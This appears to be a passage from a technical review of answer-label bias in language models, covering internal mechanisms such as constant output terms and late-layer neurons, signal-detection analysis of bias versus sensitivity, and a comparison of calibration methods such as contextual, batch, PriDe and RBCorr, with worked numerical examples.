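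In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron that corrects a bias towards common tokens. On average, the model predicts these tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, and the neuron suppresses them and promotes rare ones. A late neuron of this kind could reduce a preference for "A" that earlier layers had written. But it would shift the model's predictions towards the frequencies of ordinary text, where "A" is far more common than "D", and a balanced test needs the two to be equally likely. Stolfo and colleagues studied ordinary text, so it is unknown how strongly these neurons affect answer labels.

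### Constant terms at the output

A model can also favour a label after its last layer has finished. The learned offset of the usual final normalisation, b, is the same for every input, and some models also add a learned number to each token's logit after the unembedding. Together they contribute a constant to the gap between D and B:

c = b · (w_D − w_B) + (b_D − b_B)

where b_D and b_B are the numbers added to the two labels' logits, and w_D and w_B are again their unembedding columns. No layer can change c. The layers can only outweigh it.

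*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) compared this last stage in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Both models have a normalisation offset, and BERT adds two further bias terms.

A constant like this can make logit lens readings misleading. The lens applies the final normalisation at every layer, so it adds c to every reading. If c is 0.8, the average gap could look like a preference for D that exists from the first layer and passes unchanged through the network, even though the residual stream never contained it. Subtracting c from each reading removes the problem, and c can be calculated from the weights without running the model.

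The constant term c also creates an exception to the rule that entropy neurons don't change the choice, because they shrink only the part of the gap that comes from the stream. Suppose the stream favours B by 0.5 and c favours D by 0.3, so B wins by 0.2. If the entropy neurons double the size of the stream, B's advantage from the stream falls to 0.25 while c still favours D by 0.3, and D wins by 0.05. In a model with a constant term, lowering confidence can therefore make a label preference outweigh the content.

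Llama models avoid this because, as Stolfo and colleagues note, they use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation with no offset. If the unembedding has no bias either, c is zero, and any preference at the output has to come through the residual stream. This applies to the preference for D that Choi and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B. Outsiders can check other open models for a constant term by listing their parameters, but they can't check closed models.

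Removing the constant terms doesn't rule out a nearly constant preference, though. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes outlier dimensions, a few entries of the last layer's state that take extreme values on most inputs. They occur in many modern models and work with the unembedding to favour common tokens. If entry i has about the same value m after normalisation on every question, it adds roughly

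m · (W_iD − W_iB)

to the gap between D and B, where W_iD and W_iB are the weights that connect the entry to the two labels. In practice this would look much like c, even in a model with no bias terms. The other entries can together outweigh the outliers when the context calls for a less common token, so a preference that comes from them would show mainly on questions where the rest of the state doesn't clearly favour one answer.

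## Whether the preference is constant or grows when the model is unsure

A preference for D can show mainly on close questions for two reasons. The model may add the same amount to D's score on every question, which changes the answer only when another label leads by less than that amount. Or it may add more when it is unsure. A single fixed correction can cancel the bias only in the first case.

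### Constant and question-dependent bias

Write z_i(x) for the score of label i on question x, and e_i(x) for the evidence that the question's content gives for that label. The two hypotheses are

z_i(x) = e_i(x) + a_i  (constant offset)

z_i(x) = e_i(x) + a_i(x)  (question-dependent bias)

If the preference is constant, a_i is the same on every question. Otherwise it varies, and the usual proposal is that it grows as the evidence weakens. The digit bias that Shao and colleagues studied may work this way, since they saw the digit 1 move ahead of other digits in late layers when the model was unsure.

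Suppose that on a balanced yes/no test, the content of each question puts "Yes" ahead of "No" by 1 when "Yes" is right and behind by 1 when "No" is right. A constant bias of +2 toward "Yes" changes these gaps to +3 and +1, so the model always answers "Yes" and scores 50%. Subtracting 2 from every gap raises accuracy to 100%, because the bias hid the information about the right answer but didn't remove it.

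For the second hypothesis, suppose that 60 of 100 questions have evidence of +1 or −1, that the other 40 have none, and that the +2 for "Yes" appears only on those 40. "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions in each group, and the model breaks ties at random.

| Correction | 30 clear "Yes" questions | 30 clear "No" questions | 40 unclear questions | Share of "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
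| None | +1, Yes | −1, No | +2, Yes | 70% | 80% |
| Subtract 1.5 everywhere | −0.5, No | −2.5, No | +0.5, Yes | 40% | 50% |
| Subtract 2 everywhere | −1, No | −3, No | 0, tie | 20% | 50% |
| Subtract 2 on unclear questions only | +1, Yes | −1, No | 0, tie | 50% | 80% |

Only the last correction balances the labels without lowering accuracy, and it requires knowing which questions are unclear. Accuracy stays at 80% because the model still answers the 40 unclear questions at chance. Subtracting 1.5 on every question brings the share of "Yes" answers closer to half but lowers accuracy by 30 points, so a more even spread of labels doesn't prove that the correction worked.

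### A shifted threshold and lost information

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements, quantifies this difference. It models the label gaps on all the "Yes" questions as one bell curve and the gaps on all the "No" questions as another. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the curves' centres, in units of their width. The criterion c is the position of the model's threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A constant offset shifts both curves equally, which changes c but not d′. If the evidence is weak, the curves overlap and no threshold can separate them.

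For curves of equal width, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  and  c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

H is the share of "Yes" questions that the model answers with "Yes", and FA (false alarms) is the share of "No" questions that it answers with "Yes". The function z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations. A negative c means the model leans towards "Yes".

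Qwen3-0.6B, the very small model in the study by Hasan and colleagues, had a hit rate (H) of about 0.94 and a false-alarm rate (FA) of about 0.905. These rates give a c of about −1.43, which is a strong bias, but a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.24. Removing the bias by moving the model's threshold to the midpoint would raise accuracy on a balanced test only from about 52% to 55%.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes the opposite case in a model of the same size. The model had to judge whether conclusions were valid, and it answered "Yes" every time, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. With H and FA both at 100%, z is infinite, so sensitivity can't be measured from the answers. But the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits was larger for the valid conclusion in 88.7% of random pairings of a valid and an invalid one (the AUC). All the gaps lay on the "Yes" side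 of zero, by about 4.6 standard deviations, and one fitted threshold raised accuracy to 81%.

The preference is close to a constant offset. If the two curves are equally wide, then d′ = √2 · z(AUC), which gives 1.71 here, and the best possible accuracy is about 80%. A single threshold therefore recovered nearly all the accuracy possible from the gap. The offset may still have varied between questions, which would add noise and lower the AUC. A linear probe on the model's layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.96, so some information about validity also failed to reach the gap, and no threshold can recover it.

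The assumption of equal widths often fails. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) examined how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and found that in instruction-tuned models one curve was 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide as the other. At a ratio of 1.9, moving the threshold so that false alarms fall from 50% to 16% raises the calculated d′ by nearly 0.5, even though the curves haven't changed. Researchers who compute d′ from answers alone can therefore mistake a change in bias for a change in ability. The AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the gaps.

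Information can also reach the answer with its sign reversed. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. On newspaper articles, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01, meaning that it tended to lean more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. Yet linear probes on the models' internal states separated the same articles well, with a median d′ of 2.66. Laubrock points out that a response bias can't produce this inversion. Shifting every text's score by a constant doesn't change which texts lean more towards "AI", so calibration with a constant can't correct the inversion either.

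### A late lean that the output did not keep

An offset can also change between layers. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) followed one in gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned Google model with 42 layers. They asked yes/no questions whose answers depended on a cue earlier in the prompt. For example, a prompt mentions a fishing rod and then a bank, and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature or, in a second version, a financial institution. A second set of questions used a capital city that the prompt had just renamed, and a third used a person whose gender the prompt revealed.

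The model had to answer both versions correctly to score, so always answering "Yes" would score 0% and guessing would score 25%. Lepori and colleagues made the task harder by adding up to five random Wikipedia sentences, and accuracy dropped sharply. For each set, they analyzed the model's internals on the prompts where its accuracy was closest to 50%. On those prompts, it scored 50% for ambiguous words, 49% for capitals and 85% for gender.

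The paper attributes the errors to timing. The question's tokens draw on the word "bank" within a limited range of layers, the critical window. If the model hasn't linked "bank" to the fishing rod by then, later improvements in how it represents the word don't affect the answer. To test this, the researchers blocked attention to the cue in five layers at a time. Accuracy fell when those layers were in roughly the first half of the network and hardly changed when they were later. Blocking attention to the distracting sentences raised accuracy, again only in the first half.

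Copying the state of the ambiguous word from a later layer back into an earlier one also raised accuracy. The best pair of layers was chosen separately for each question, which would inflate any gain, but random noise with a similar search raised accuracy far less.

The label gap fits this timing. For questions whose right answer was "yes", Lepori and colleagues compared the average logit-lens gap when the model answered correctly with the gap when it answered incorrectly. They did the same for the "no" questions. This comparison cancels any offset shared by both groups. The groups began to separate around the middle of the network, and the difference was clear by about layer 20. In the 26-layer gemma-2-2b-it, the critical window ended around layer 10.

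The paper's appendix shows the gaps themselves, which clearly favour "no" in the first half of the layers and "yes" in the second. From about layer 20 to layer 30, the average gap favours "yes" even in the groups of questions that the model goes on to answer with "no", though by less than in the groups it answers with "yes".

In the example with evidence of ±1, an offset of +2 at layer 25 would make the gaps there +3 and +1. Someone looking only at the sign would predict "yes" for both questions. If the later layers then subtract 2 from each gap, the model ends at +1 and −1 and gives different answers. The sizes of the gaps at layer 25 already distinguished the two questions, but their signs did not. A strong label preference in the late layers therefore doesn't have to determine the final answer. In Gemma, the sign became a reliable guide to that answer only in the last several layers.

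It is less certain that the late layers subtracted an offset, because a logit lens biased towards "yes" by a similar amount on every question would produce the same pattern. There is some reason to suspect the lens, since Da Silva and colleagues found that it gave a single token nearly all the probability in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B. The curves are also averages over groups, so they don't show that every question leaned towards "yes" at layer 25 or that each one shifted back by the same amount.

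Lepori and colleagues' questions could be used to test the two hypotheses directly. Each question has two versions with opposite right answers, so averaging their gaps largely cancels the effect of the content and leaves the offset. Adding distractors weakens the evidence without changing the question. As distractors increase from zero to five, a constant offset should stay the same, while a bias that depends on uncertainty should grow.

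### Wrong answers and hard questions

The usual argument that the bias grows with uncertainty is that models show stronger label preferences when they answer incorrectly. Choi and colleagues counted how often each letter appeared among right and wrong answers on ARC-Challenge. Llama-3-8B's preference for D and Bloomz's preference for A were stronger among the wrong answers.

A constant offset towards D also predicts that D will be more common among wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model faces 400 questions whose right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, and D's score always gets an extra 2. On 240 of the questions, also evenly spread, the model has evidence that adds 3 to the right letter's score, so it answers correctly. On the other 160 it has no evidence, so it always answers D. D then accounts for 36% of the right answers and 100% of the wrong ones, although its offset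 never changed. Sorting by correctness also exaggerates the contrast, because the offset creates wrong answers by changing other letters to D.

Evidence from images has the same weakness, with one exception. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) built questions about photographs of birds, cars, food and other subjects. They made the questions harder by choosing wrong options whose descriptions were more similar to the right one. On easy bird questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose the four letters about equally often and answered every question correctly. On the hard ones, its accuracy was 37.5%, and it chose A nearly three times as often as A was right. This happened whether the letters ran from A to D or from D to A, so the preference was for the letter rather than its position. A constant bias towards A could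 produce both results if it were too weak to change the answers to easy questions but strong enough to change many answers to hard ones.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B is the exception. When its options were labelled from D to A, it mildly favoured A, the last option, on easy and medium questions, but strongly favoured D, the first option, on hard ones. A fixed bias for each letter and each position can't easily explain this, because the option with the largest total bias should be the favourite at every level of difficulty. Something in the bias must have changed with the questions. Uncertainty itself may not have caused the change, since the hard questions also had more similar option texts.

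Atabuzzaman and colleagues built a correction that grows when the model's confidence is low. It raised LLaVA's accuracy on nearly all the medium and hard sets, by up to 21 points. Showing that the bias itself grows would require comparing this correction with one of fixed size.

### How evenly a push affects different questions

Laubrock measured a label preference text by text, which is closer to what the question requires. He studied six families of open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, comparing the pretrained base model in each with its post-trained version. The prompt stated that 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. An ideal judge who accepts this figure should shift the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

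ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

In the base models, the statement acted much like a constant offset. The average shift was 0.18 to 1.40, depending on the model, and it was nearly the same on every text, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.33. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, well beyond the ideal, and the shift varied considerably between texts, with standard deviations of up to 3.14.

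Part of this unevenness may come from scale. Post-training made all the log-odds more extreme, and the largest shift and the largest standard deviation both grew roughly eight- to tenfold, so the shift may be about as even as before relative to its size. The standard deviation also doesn't show whether the texts that shifted most were the ones the model was least sure about. Finally, Laubrock created this preference with a sentence in the prompt, and a preference that the model has without such a prompt could behave differently.

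His results on option order are closer to ordinary answer bias. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of short chat messages AI-written when the prompt named the options in one order, and none of them when the order was reversed. Across the models, changing the order moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. Position preference therefore mostly shifted the threshold and had a smaller effect on how well the answers separated the texts.

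A related bias gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty is a general cause of bias. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) studied models that grade text and give higher scores in languages with less training data. If uncertainty were the only cause, texts that the model finds harder to predict should also get higher scores within a single language. This pattern was inconsistent across 23 languages, and in two sets of chat tasks the harder-to-predict texts mostly got lower scores. The models were scoring quality rather than choosing answer labels, so the comparison is only suggestive.

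### Adding an "I don't know" option

Choi and colleagues reasoned that a model might rely less on its preferred letter if it could express uncertainty. They added "I don't know" to the options but still took the most probable original option as the answer. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 60.7%, and its CKLD, which measures the mismatch between chosen and correct labels, fell from 0.494 to 0.231. Over eight runs with reshuffled options, its mean accuracy rose from 53.2% to 62.7%. Bloomz gained 5 points and Mistral-7B gained 2.4.

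The extra line in the prompt must have changed the gaps among A, B, C and D, because taking probability away from all four in equal proportion can't change which of them is ahead. Choi and colleagues' other versions of the new option suggest that this change had little to do with letting an unsure model express uncertainty instead of choosing D. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, in percent.

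| Extra option | Llama-3-8B | Bloomz-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 43.9 |
| "I don't know", placed last | 60.7 | 48.9 |
| "I don't know", placed last, with Bias Node Pruning | 65.3 | 48.8 |
| "I don't know", placed first | 67.9 | 44.2 |
| Four copies of "I don't know" | 72.4 | 43.9 |
| "I know the answer" | 63.4 | 50.1 |

It is unclear from the paper whether the last three rows also include the pruning. The option "I know the answer" expresses the opposite of uncertainty, but it helped both models about as much as "I don't know" did. Mistral's accuracy instead fell to 11.4% with that option. This is so far below chance that Mistral probably chose the new option often and had those choices counted as errors.

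The results don't fit another possible explanation, that the new option draws the model's preference for a place in the list. Llama-3 favours D, which is normally the last option, and a fifth option added at the end takes that position. But Llama-3 gained at least as much when the new option came first. Bloomz favours A, so it should have gained most when the option that can't win was placed at A, but nearly all of its gain disappeared. The new option's effect shows that the bias depends on the prompt and so isn't a strictly constant offset, but it doesn't show that the bias grows with uncertainty.

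How the answer is read matters even more for Llama-3. Choi and colleagues also let the models write a reply and matched its words to the closest option, as they had to do for closed models. Without any extra option, Llama-3 then scored 65.7% on ARC-Challenge with a CKLD of 0.007, so almost none of its preference for D appeared in its written answers. Adding "I don't know" raised accuracy to only 66.9%. The added option had a larger effect on the written answers of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, raising its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 36.4% to 47.0% and lowering its CKLD from 0.331 to 0.023.

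## Whether calibrating the output removes the bias

Calibration corrects the label scores after the network has produced them. Researchers estimate the model's bias toward each label and subtract it from that label's score, leaving the weights and internal states unchanged. Most methods apply the same correction to every input, which suits a constant bias, and differ in how they estimate that correction.

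### Dividing by a prior

The estimate usually takes the form of a prior π_i, the probability that the model gives label i when nothing in the question favours any answer. Dividing the label's probability on question x by its prior gives the corrected score, and the highest score wins:

score_i(x) = p_i(x) / π_i

Suppose a model slightly prefers A on one question but prefers A much more strongly when it has no evidence.

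| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on this question | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Corrected score | 0.80 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Calibration changes the answer from A to B. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction, and A's lead over B shrinks by ln(0.50 / 0.20), or about 0.92. The lead was 0.13, so B finishes ahead by 0.78. Calibration subtracts the same 0.92 on every other question, so A stays ahead of B only where it led by more than that.

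Guo and Yuan (2026) point out in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* that, with two labels, all methods of this kind reduce to one rule: the corrected model answers "Yes" when the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" exceeds a reference point r. Without calibration, r is zero, and each method sets it to a different value.

### Five ways to estimate the prior

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the prior from inputs without content. Keep the instructions and any solved examples, replace the question with "N/A", then with "[MASK]", then with an empty string, and average the label probabilities over the three runs:

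π_i = ⅓ [ p_i("N/A") + p_i("[MASK]") + p_i("") ]

The method needs no data beyond the prompt. It relies on the assumptions that an unbiased model would give every label the same probability after "N/A", and that the model's preference among labels is the same on real questions. The second assumption is more doubtful, because few real questions resemble "N/A".

Domain-context calibration (Fei and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula but replaces "N/A" with strings of random words from the task's own texts. If the vocabulary of film reviews already biases a model towards "negative", random words from reviews will reveal a bias that "N/A" would miss. The method needs some unlabelled texts, and it works to the extent that the random words represent the domain without favouring an answer.

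Batch calibration (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) drops artificial inputs and averages over N real test questions:

corrected_i(x) = ln p_i(x) − (1/N) Σ_j ln p_i(x_j)

This calibration method needs a batch of questions but not their answers. It assumes that the evidence in the questions averages out across the batch, so whatever remains in the average is the model's preference for certain labels. This assumption roughly holds when each label is correct equally often.

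PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant for multiple-choice questions and uses a permutation test. Take a small sample of questions, run each one n times, once for each rotation of its n option texts, and average the log-probabilities to cancel the content:

π_i ∝ exp( (1/n) Σ_r ln p_i(x rotated by r) )

PriDe averages these priors over the sample and divides the model's option probabilities on the remaining questions by that average, so each remaining question takes only one run. For 1,000 four-option questions with a sample of 50, this takes 1,150 runs, against 4,000 for rotating every question. PriDe works without the right answers, but it assumes that the preference is about the same on the sampled questions as on the rest, and that it combines with the content by multiplying probabilities (adding logits). Because only the option texts move while the letters stay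 in place, the prior mixes preference for a letter with preference for a place in the list. The method also has no direct equivalent for yes/no questions, where the meaning of "Yes" can't be moved to "No".

RBCorr, the method Bhatt and Ivanova propose, uses the same subtraction as batch calibration but averages over a separate set of questions with known answers. It uses those answers only to balance the set, so that each label is right equally often. Bhatt and Ivanova tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions and redrew each set 100 times. Larger sets improved accuracy only slightly, and 100 questions were generally enough for a stable correction.

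### How the methods compare

Bhatt and Ivanova tested RBCorr on their 12 models with about 6,600 yes/no questions, 12,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and 12,000 from MMLU. The smaller Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 models gained the most accuracy, averaged over the ten datasets. The direct comparison with the older methods covers only Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. The table shows some of the results for the base model, with each cell giving accuracy and then bias, measured as the total variation distance from an even spread of answers.

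| Questions | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes/no | 74.2%, 0.203 | 86.0%, 0.021 | 86.3%, 0.117 | 86.6%, 0.009 |
| Short stories, yes/no | 59.0%, 0.410 | 70.8%, 0.287 | 85.5%, 0.103 | 87.9%, 0.009 |
| SNLI, three labels | 49.0%, 0.333 | 60.7%, 0.304 | 53.3%, 0.190 | 54.4%, 0.111 |
| MMLU humanities | 52.5%, 0.125 | 42.5%, 0.534 | 52.1%, 0.143 | 51.8%, 0.064 |
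| MMLU science and maths | 52.1%, 0.146 | 41.6%, 0.516 | 52.4%, 0.113 | 52.3%, 0.038 |

Calibration worked best on the short stories, which ask questions such as whether Julie is in the park after a sentence that puts her there. A bias of 0.410 on this balanced yes/no test means the model answered "No" about 91% of the time. Accuracy was 59%, so nearly all of its few "Yes" answers must have been right. The model could therefore tell the two kinds of question apart, but its preference for "No" usually outweighed the evidence for "Yes". RBCorr removed almost all the bias and raised accuracy to 87.9%.

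On SNLI, the most even answers weren't the most accurate. Contextual calibration barely changed the bias but raised accuracy by 11.7 points, while RBCorr removed two thirds of the bias and raised accuracy by 5.4. A model can spread its answers evenly over three labels and still give many questions the wrong label.

Contextual calibration did serious damage on MMLU, where there was little bias to correct. In the humanities, it raised the bias to 0.534, equivalent to the model choosing one letter for 78% of its answers. This is probably because a prompt with "N/A" in place of a question doesn't show which letter the model prefers when it has four options. Without options, a high score for "A" may just reflect that "A" is a common word. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points in any of the four MMLU groups.

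Bhatt and Ivanova write that RBCorr reduced bias the most in nearly all cases. In their results, it did so in all 12 comparisons on two- and three-label questions but in only 3 of the 8 on MMLU. Batch calibration did slightly better in the other five. RBCorr increased the bias in three of the eight MMLU comparisons, by at most 0.04. Choosing between the two methods matters much less than avoiding an unsuitable artificial input.

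Batch calibration can also fail to balance the answers, even on a balanced test. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B whether short excerpts from computer logs showed an anomaly, which half of them did. They tested each model on four sets of logs with three kinds of prompt, for 24 combinations in total. They counted a combination as lopsided if the model answered "anomaly" in under 15% or over 85% of cases. Eleven combinations were lopsided before correction, 10 after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration.

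Subtracting the average gap balances the answers only if about half the gaps are above the average and half below. Suppose 90 questions have a gap of +1 towards "anomaly" and 10 have a gap of +11. The average is +2, so the correction turns a model that always answers "anomaly" into one that answers "normal" 90% of the time. A skew like this may explain the result, but confirming it would require the individual scores.

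More evidence did help. When the prompt included the three most similar past incidents with their correct labels, none of the eight combinations was lopsided before calibration or after batch calibration, though contextual calibration made two of them lopsided. Patel and colleagues conclude that correcting a fixed label preference can't reproduce the effect of the retrieved incidents, because those incidents change with each question.

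### When the true labels are unbalanced

Batch calibration has a deeper problem when one label really is right more often, because it treats the surplus of right answers as bias. Let m_Y be the average gap on questions whose right answer is "Yes", m_N the average on the "No" questions, and ρ the share of "Yes" questions in the batch. The reference point is the average over the whole batch:

r = ρ m_Y + (1 − ρ) m_N = (m_Y + m_N)/2 + (ρ − ½)(m_Y − m_N)

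The first term is the midpoint between the two groups, which is the best threshold for a balanced test if the gaps in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The second term is the error, which is zero when ρ is one half and otherwise grows with the imbalance and with how well the model separates the groups.

Suppose an unbiased model's gaps average +1 on "Yes" questions and −1 on "No" questions, each with a standard deviation of 1. With its threshold at zero, the model gets 84% right. If 90% of the batch are "Yes" questions, batch calibration moves the threshold to the average gap, which is +0.8.

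| Threshold | "Yes" questions right | "No" questions right | Overall accuracy | Share of "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncorrected) | 84% | 84% | 84% | 77% |
| +0.8 (batch calibration) | 58% | 96% | 62% | 52% |
| −1.1 (best for this mix) | 98% | 46% | 93% | 94% |

Calibration made the spread of answers almost even but lowered accuracy by 22 points, so judging it by the evenness of the spread would wrongly count it as a success. The best threshold lies on the other side of zero from the calibrated one, because 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", so the model should lean towards "Yes".

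Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, provide a formula that makes the missing piece visible. Writing P* for the true probabilities and P_M for the model's, the true log-odds of label c against label 0 are

ln [P*(c|x) / P*(0|x)] = m_c(x) + k_c(x) + ln [P*(c) / P*(0)] − ln [P_M(c) / P_M(0)]

Here m_c(x) is the model's log-odds, and k_c(x) corrects for misreading of the content. The third term measures how common the labels really are, and the last is the model's prior. Standard calibration keeps only m_c(x) and the last term. Leaving out the third term is harmless when the labels are equally common, because it is then zero. If nine questions have the answer "Yes" for every one with the answer "No", the third term is ln 9, or about 2.2.

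The other methods don't use the mix of test answers as their reference, so imbalance doesn't distort their corrections in this way. RBCorr balances its set by design, and PriDe pairs every option text with every letter. Both would leave the threshold in this example at zero, which avoids the damage but misses the nine points that knowing the true mix would add. Batch calibration's good results in these comparisons come largely from balanced tests, including those of Bhatt and Ivanova. A user with unsorted questions and unknown answers can't directly check whether the answers are balanced.

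### Whether a correction transfers

If the preference depended only on the model, a correction measured once would work everywhere. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this by applying each RBCorr correction to another dataset with the same kind of question, another model in the same family, or another prompt format, changing one thing at a time. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy from a correction measured in the new setting.

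| What changed | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, points | Average change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 200 of 912 (22%) | +1.3 | −0.025 |
| Model | 105 of 1,008 (10%) | −0.1 | +0.030 |
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10%) | 0.0 | +0.014 |

On average, a correction taken from another model or prompt made the bias slightly worse. Transfer could also work from one setting to another but not in reverse.

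The success rates probably make the problem look worse than it is. On MMLU, the correction measured on the spot changed the two Llama models' accuracy by less than a point and often lowered it, so whether another correction "keeps 80% of the gain" there depends mostly on noise. The averages are more reliable, and they also show little benefit.

A constant added after the last layer would be the same for every dataset and prompt, so a correction for it would transfer between them. Poor transfer within one model means that most of the preference depends on what the model has just read. This fits the absence of such a constant in Llama models, and it is compatible both with late neurons that respond to the prompt and with a preference that forms earlier. A correction therefore has to come from the same model, prompt and type of question that it will be used on.

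### Corrections that change with the prompt

The label preference depends partly on the solved examples in the prompt, and many systems now choose different examples for every question, so a single prior can't account for those changes. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates a new prior for each prompt from how unlikely each example's label is under the model.

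They first added one example at a time to a fixed prompt and measured how the prior moved. Among examples labelled "positive", the prior for "positive" rose more when the model had given that label a low probability beforehand. Negative examples had the mirror-image effect. (On top of this, the prior tended to move away from whichever label had come last.)

The method records a value for each label c at every example:

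s_c = −ln p(c) if c is the example's label, and s_c = +ln p(c) otherwise

where p(c) is the model's probability for c just before it reads the label. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the label turns out to be "yes", then s_yes is 1.61 and s_no is −0.22. A small recurrent network, trained on questions with known answers, reads the whole sequence of these values and produces an adjustment for each label, which is then added to its log-probability. The values come from the same run that answers the question, so the method needs no extra runs once the network is trained.

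The table gives average accuracy over eight classification datasets, with three examples per prompt, chosen because their words overlapped with the question's.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Contextual calibration, repeated for every prompt | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Batch calibration | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| One correction learned from labelled data | 76.8% | 79.6% |
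| Surprise calibration | 78.7% | 81.0% |

The fairest comparison for surprise calibration is with the single learned correction, since both use labelled data. Letting the correction vary added 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.3 in the larger one, but the benefit was uneven across datasets. In the 7B model, surprise calibration raised accuracy from 67.0% to 81.2% on a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels, but by 0.2 points or less on two others.

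It is less clear that surprise itself drives the gain. When Tan and colleagues kept only the sign of each value, leaving just the order of the labels, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on three datasets and rose by 0.7 points on a fourth, which has three labels. Much of the improvement may come from learning how the order of the labels shifts the prior.

One of the eight datasets may also illustrate the imbalance problem. Its task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and about two thirds of the pairs are. On this dataset, batch calibration lowered accuracy by 0.6 points in the 3B model and 0.4 in the 7B model, while surprise calibration raised it by 4.3 and 5.7.

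### Rescaling the evidence as well as shifting it

A shift can't help a model whose evidence points the wrong way, as Laubrock found with Qwen3-8B on newspaper articles. Gundem and colleagues therefore learn a scale w_c along with the shift b_c:

L_c(x) = w_c m_c(x) + b_c

Standard calibration is the special case where the scale w_c is 1. A scale between 0 and 1 makes the model's evidence count for less, and a negative scale reverses it.

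Fitting these numbers normally requires a labelled dataset, but the method, called supervised calibration, uses only the examples already in the prompt. Given four examples, it puts two in the prompt, has the model label the other two, and repeats this with different selections and orders. It then uses the known labels as training data for a logistic regression. Because a fit to so few examples could easily be wrong, two constraints keep the correction close to the model's original predictions and make its results similar whichever examples are in the prompt.

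In tests on nine datasets with three models of about 7 billion parameters, the method's average F1 score (which combines the accuracy of a model's positive calls with how many true cases it finds) was 11.1 points higher than without calibration and 7.1 points higher than with batch calibration. A restricted version without rescaling (w_c fixed at 1) also beat the older methods, so part of the advantage comes from learning the shift from examples. The method is slower than the older ones. With eight examples, it took between 43 and 260 seconds per 256 questions, depending on how many selections it averaged over, while they took about 11 seconds.

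The most striking gain was for Qwen2-7B on film reviews with five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", where accuracy rose from 24% to 44% while the other methods stayed at 25%. Gundem and colleagues attribute this to the correction reversing the model's judgement, because the learned scale for "negative" against "very negative" was −0.19, with a shift of −1.29. With these values, however, "negative" outranks "very negative" only if the model's own log-odds for it fall below −6.8, which should be rare. The correction may therefore have worked mainly by almost never choosing "negative", though the scale and shift are averages over five runs.

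### Labels of different lengths

Labels such as "Business & Finance" take several tokens. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B heavily overused short labels such as "Sports" for this reason. The usual remedy takes the n-th root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, but this overcorrects in favour of labels whose later tokens are easy to guess.

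Suppose "Sports" has a probability of 0.20, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95. The product for the longer label is 0.043 and its cube root is 0.35, so "Sports" wins without the root and loses with it. Their method, normalised contextual calibration, also takes the root on inputs without content and divides by the result:

score(y) = P(y | x)^(1/n) / P(y | no content)^(1/n)

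If the rooted values for an input without content are 0.10 for "Sports" and 0.35 for the longer label, the final scores are 2.0 and 1.0. "Sports" wins again, this time because the text raised its probability.

Averaged over eight datasets with five examples per prompt, the method raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 54.2 to 63.5 and that of the 70B version from 56.5 to 64.5. Contextual calibration on whole labels without the root scored only 15.4 on the smaller model, because it divides the probabilities of long labels by very small priors and so chooses those labels almost regardless of the text.

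Normalised calibration still lowered scores on the two datasets with the fewest labels. On news topics, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.8 to 78.0, and on five-label film reviews the 70B version fell from 48.0 to 37.8. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the five examples had already shown the model nearly every label, so there was no bias worth correcting. For single-token labels like A, B, C and D, the root has no effect, so the method reduces to contextual calibration.

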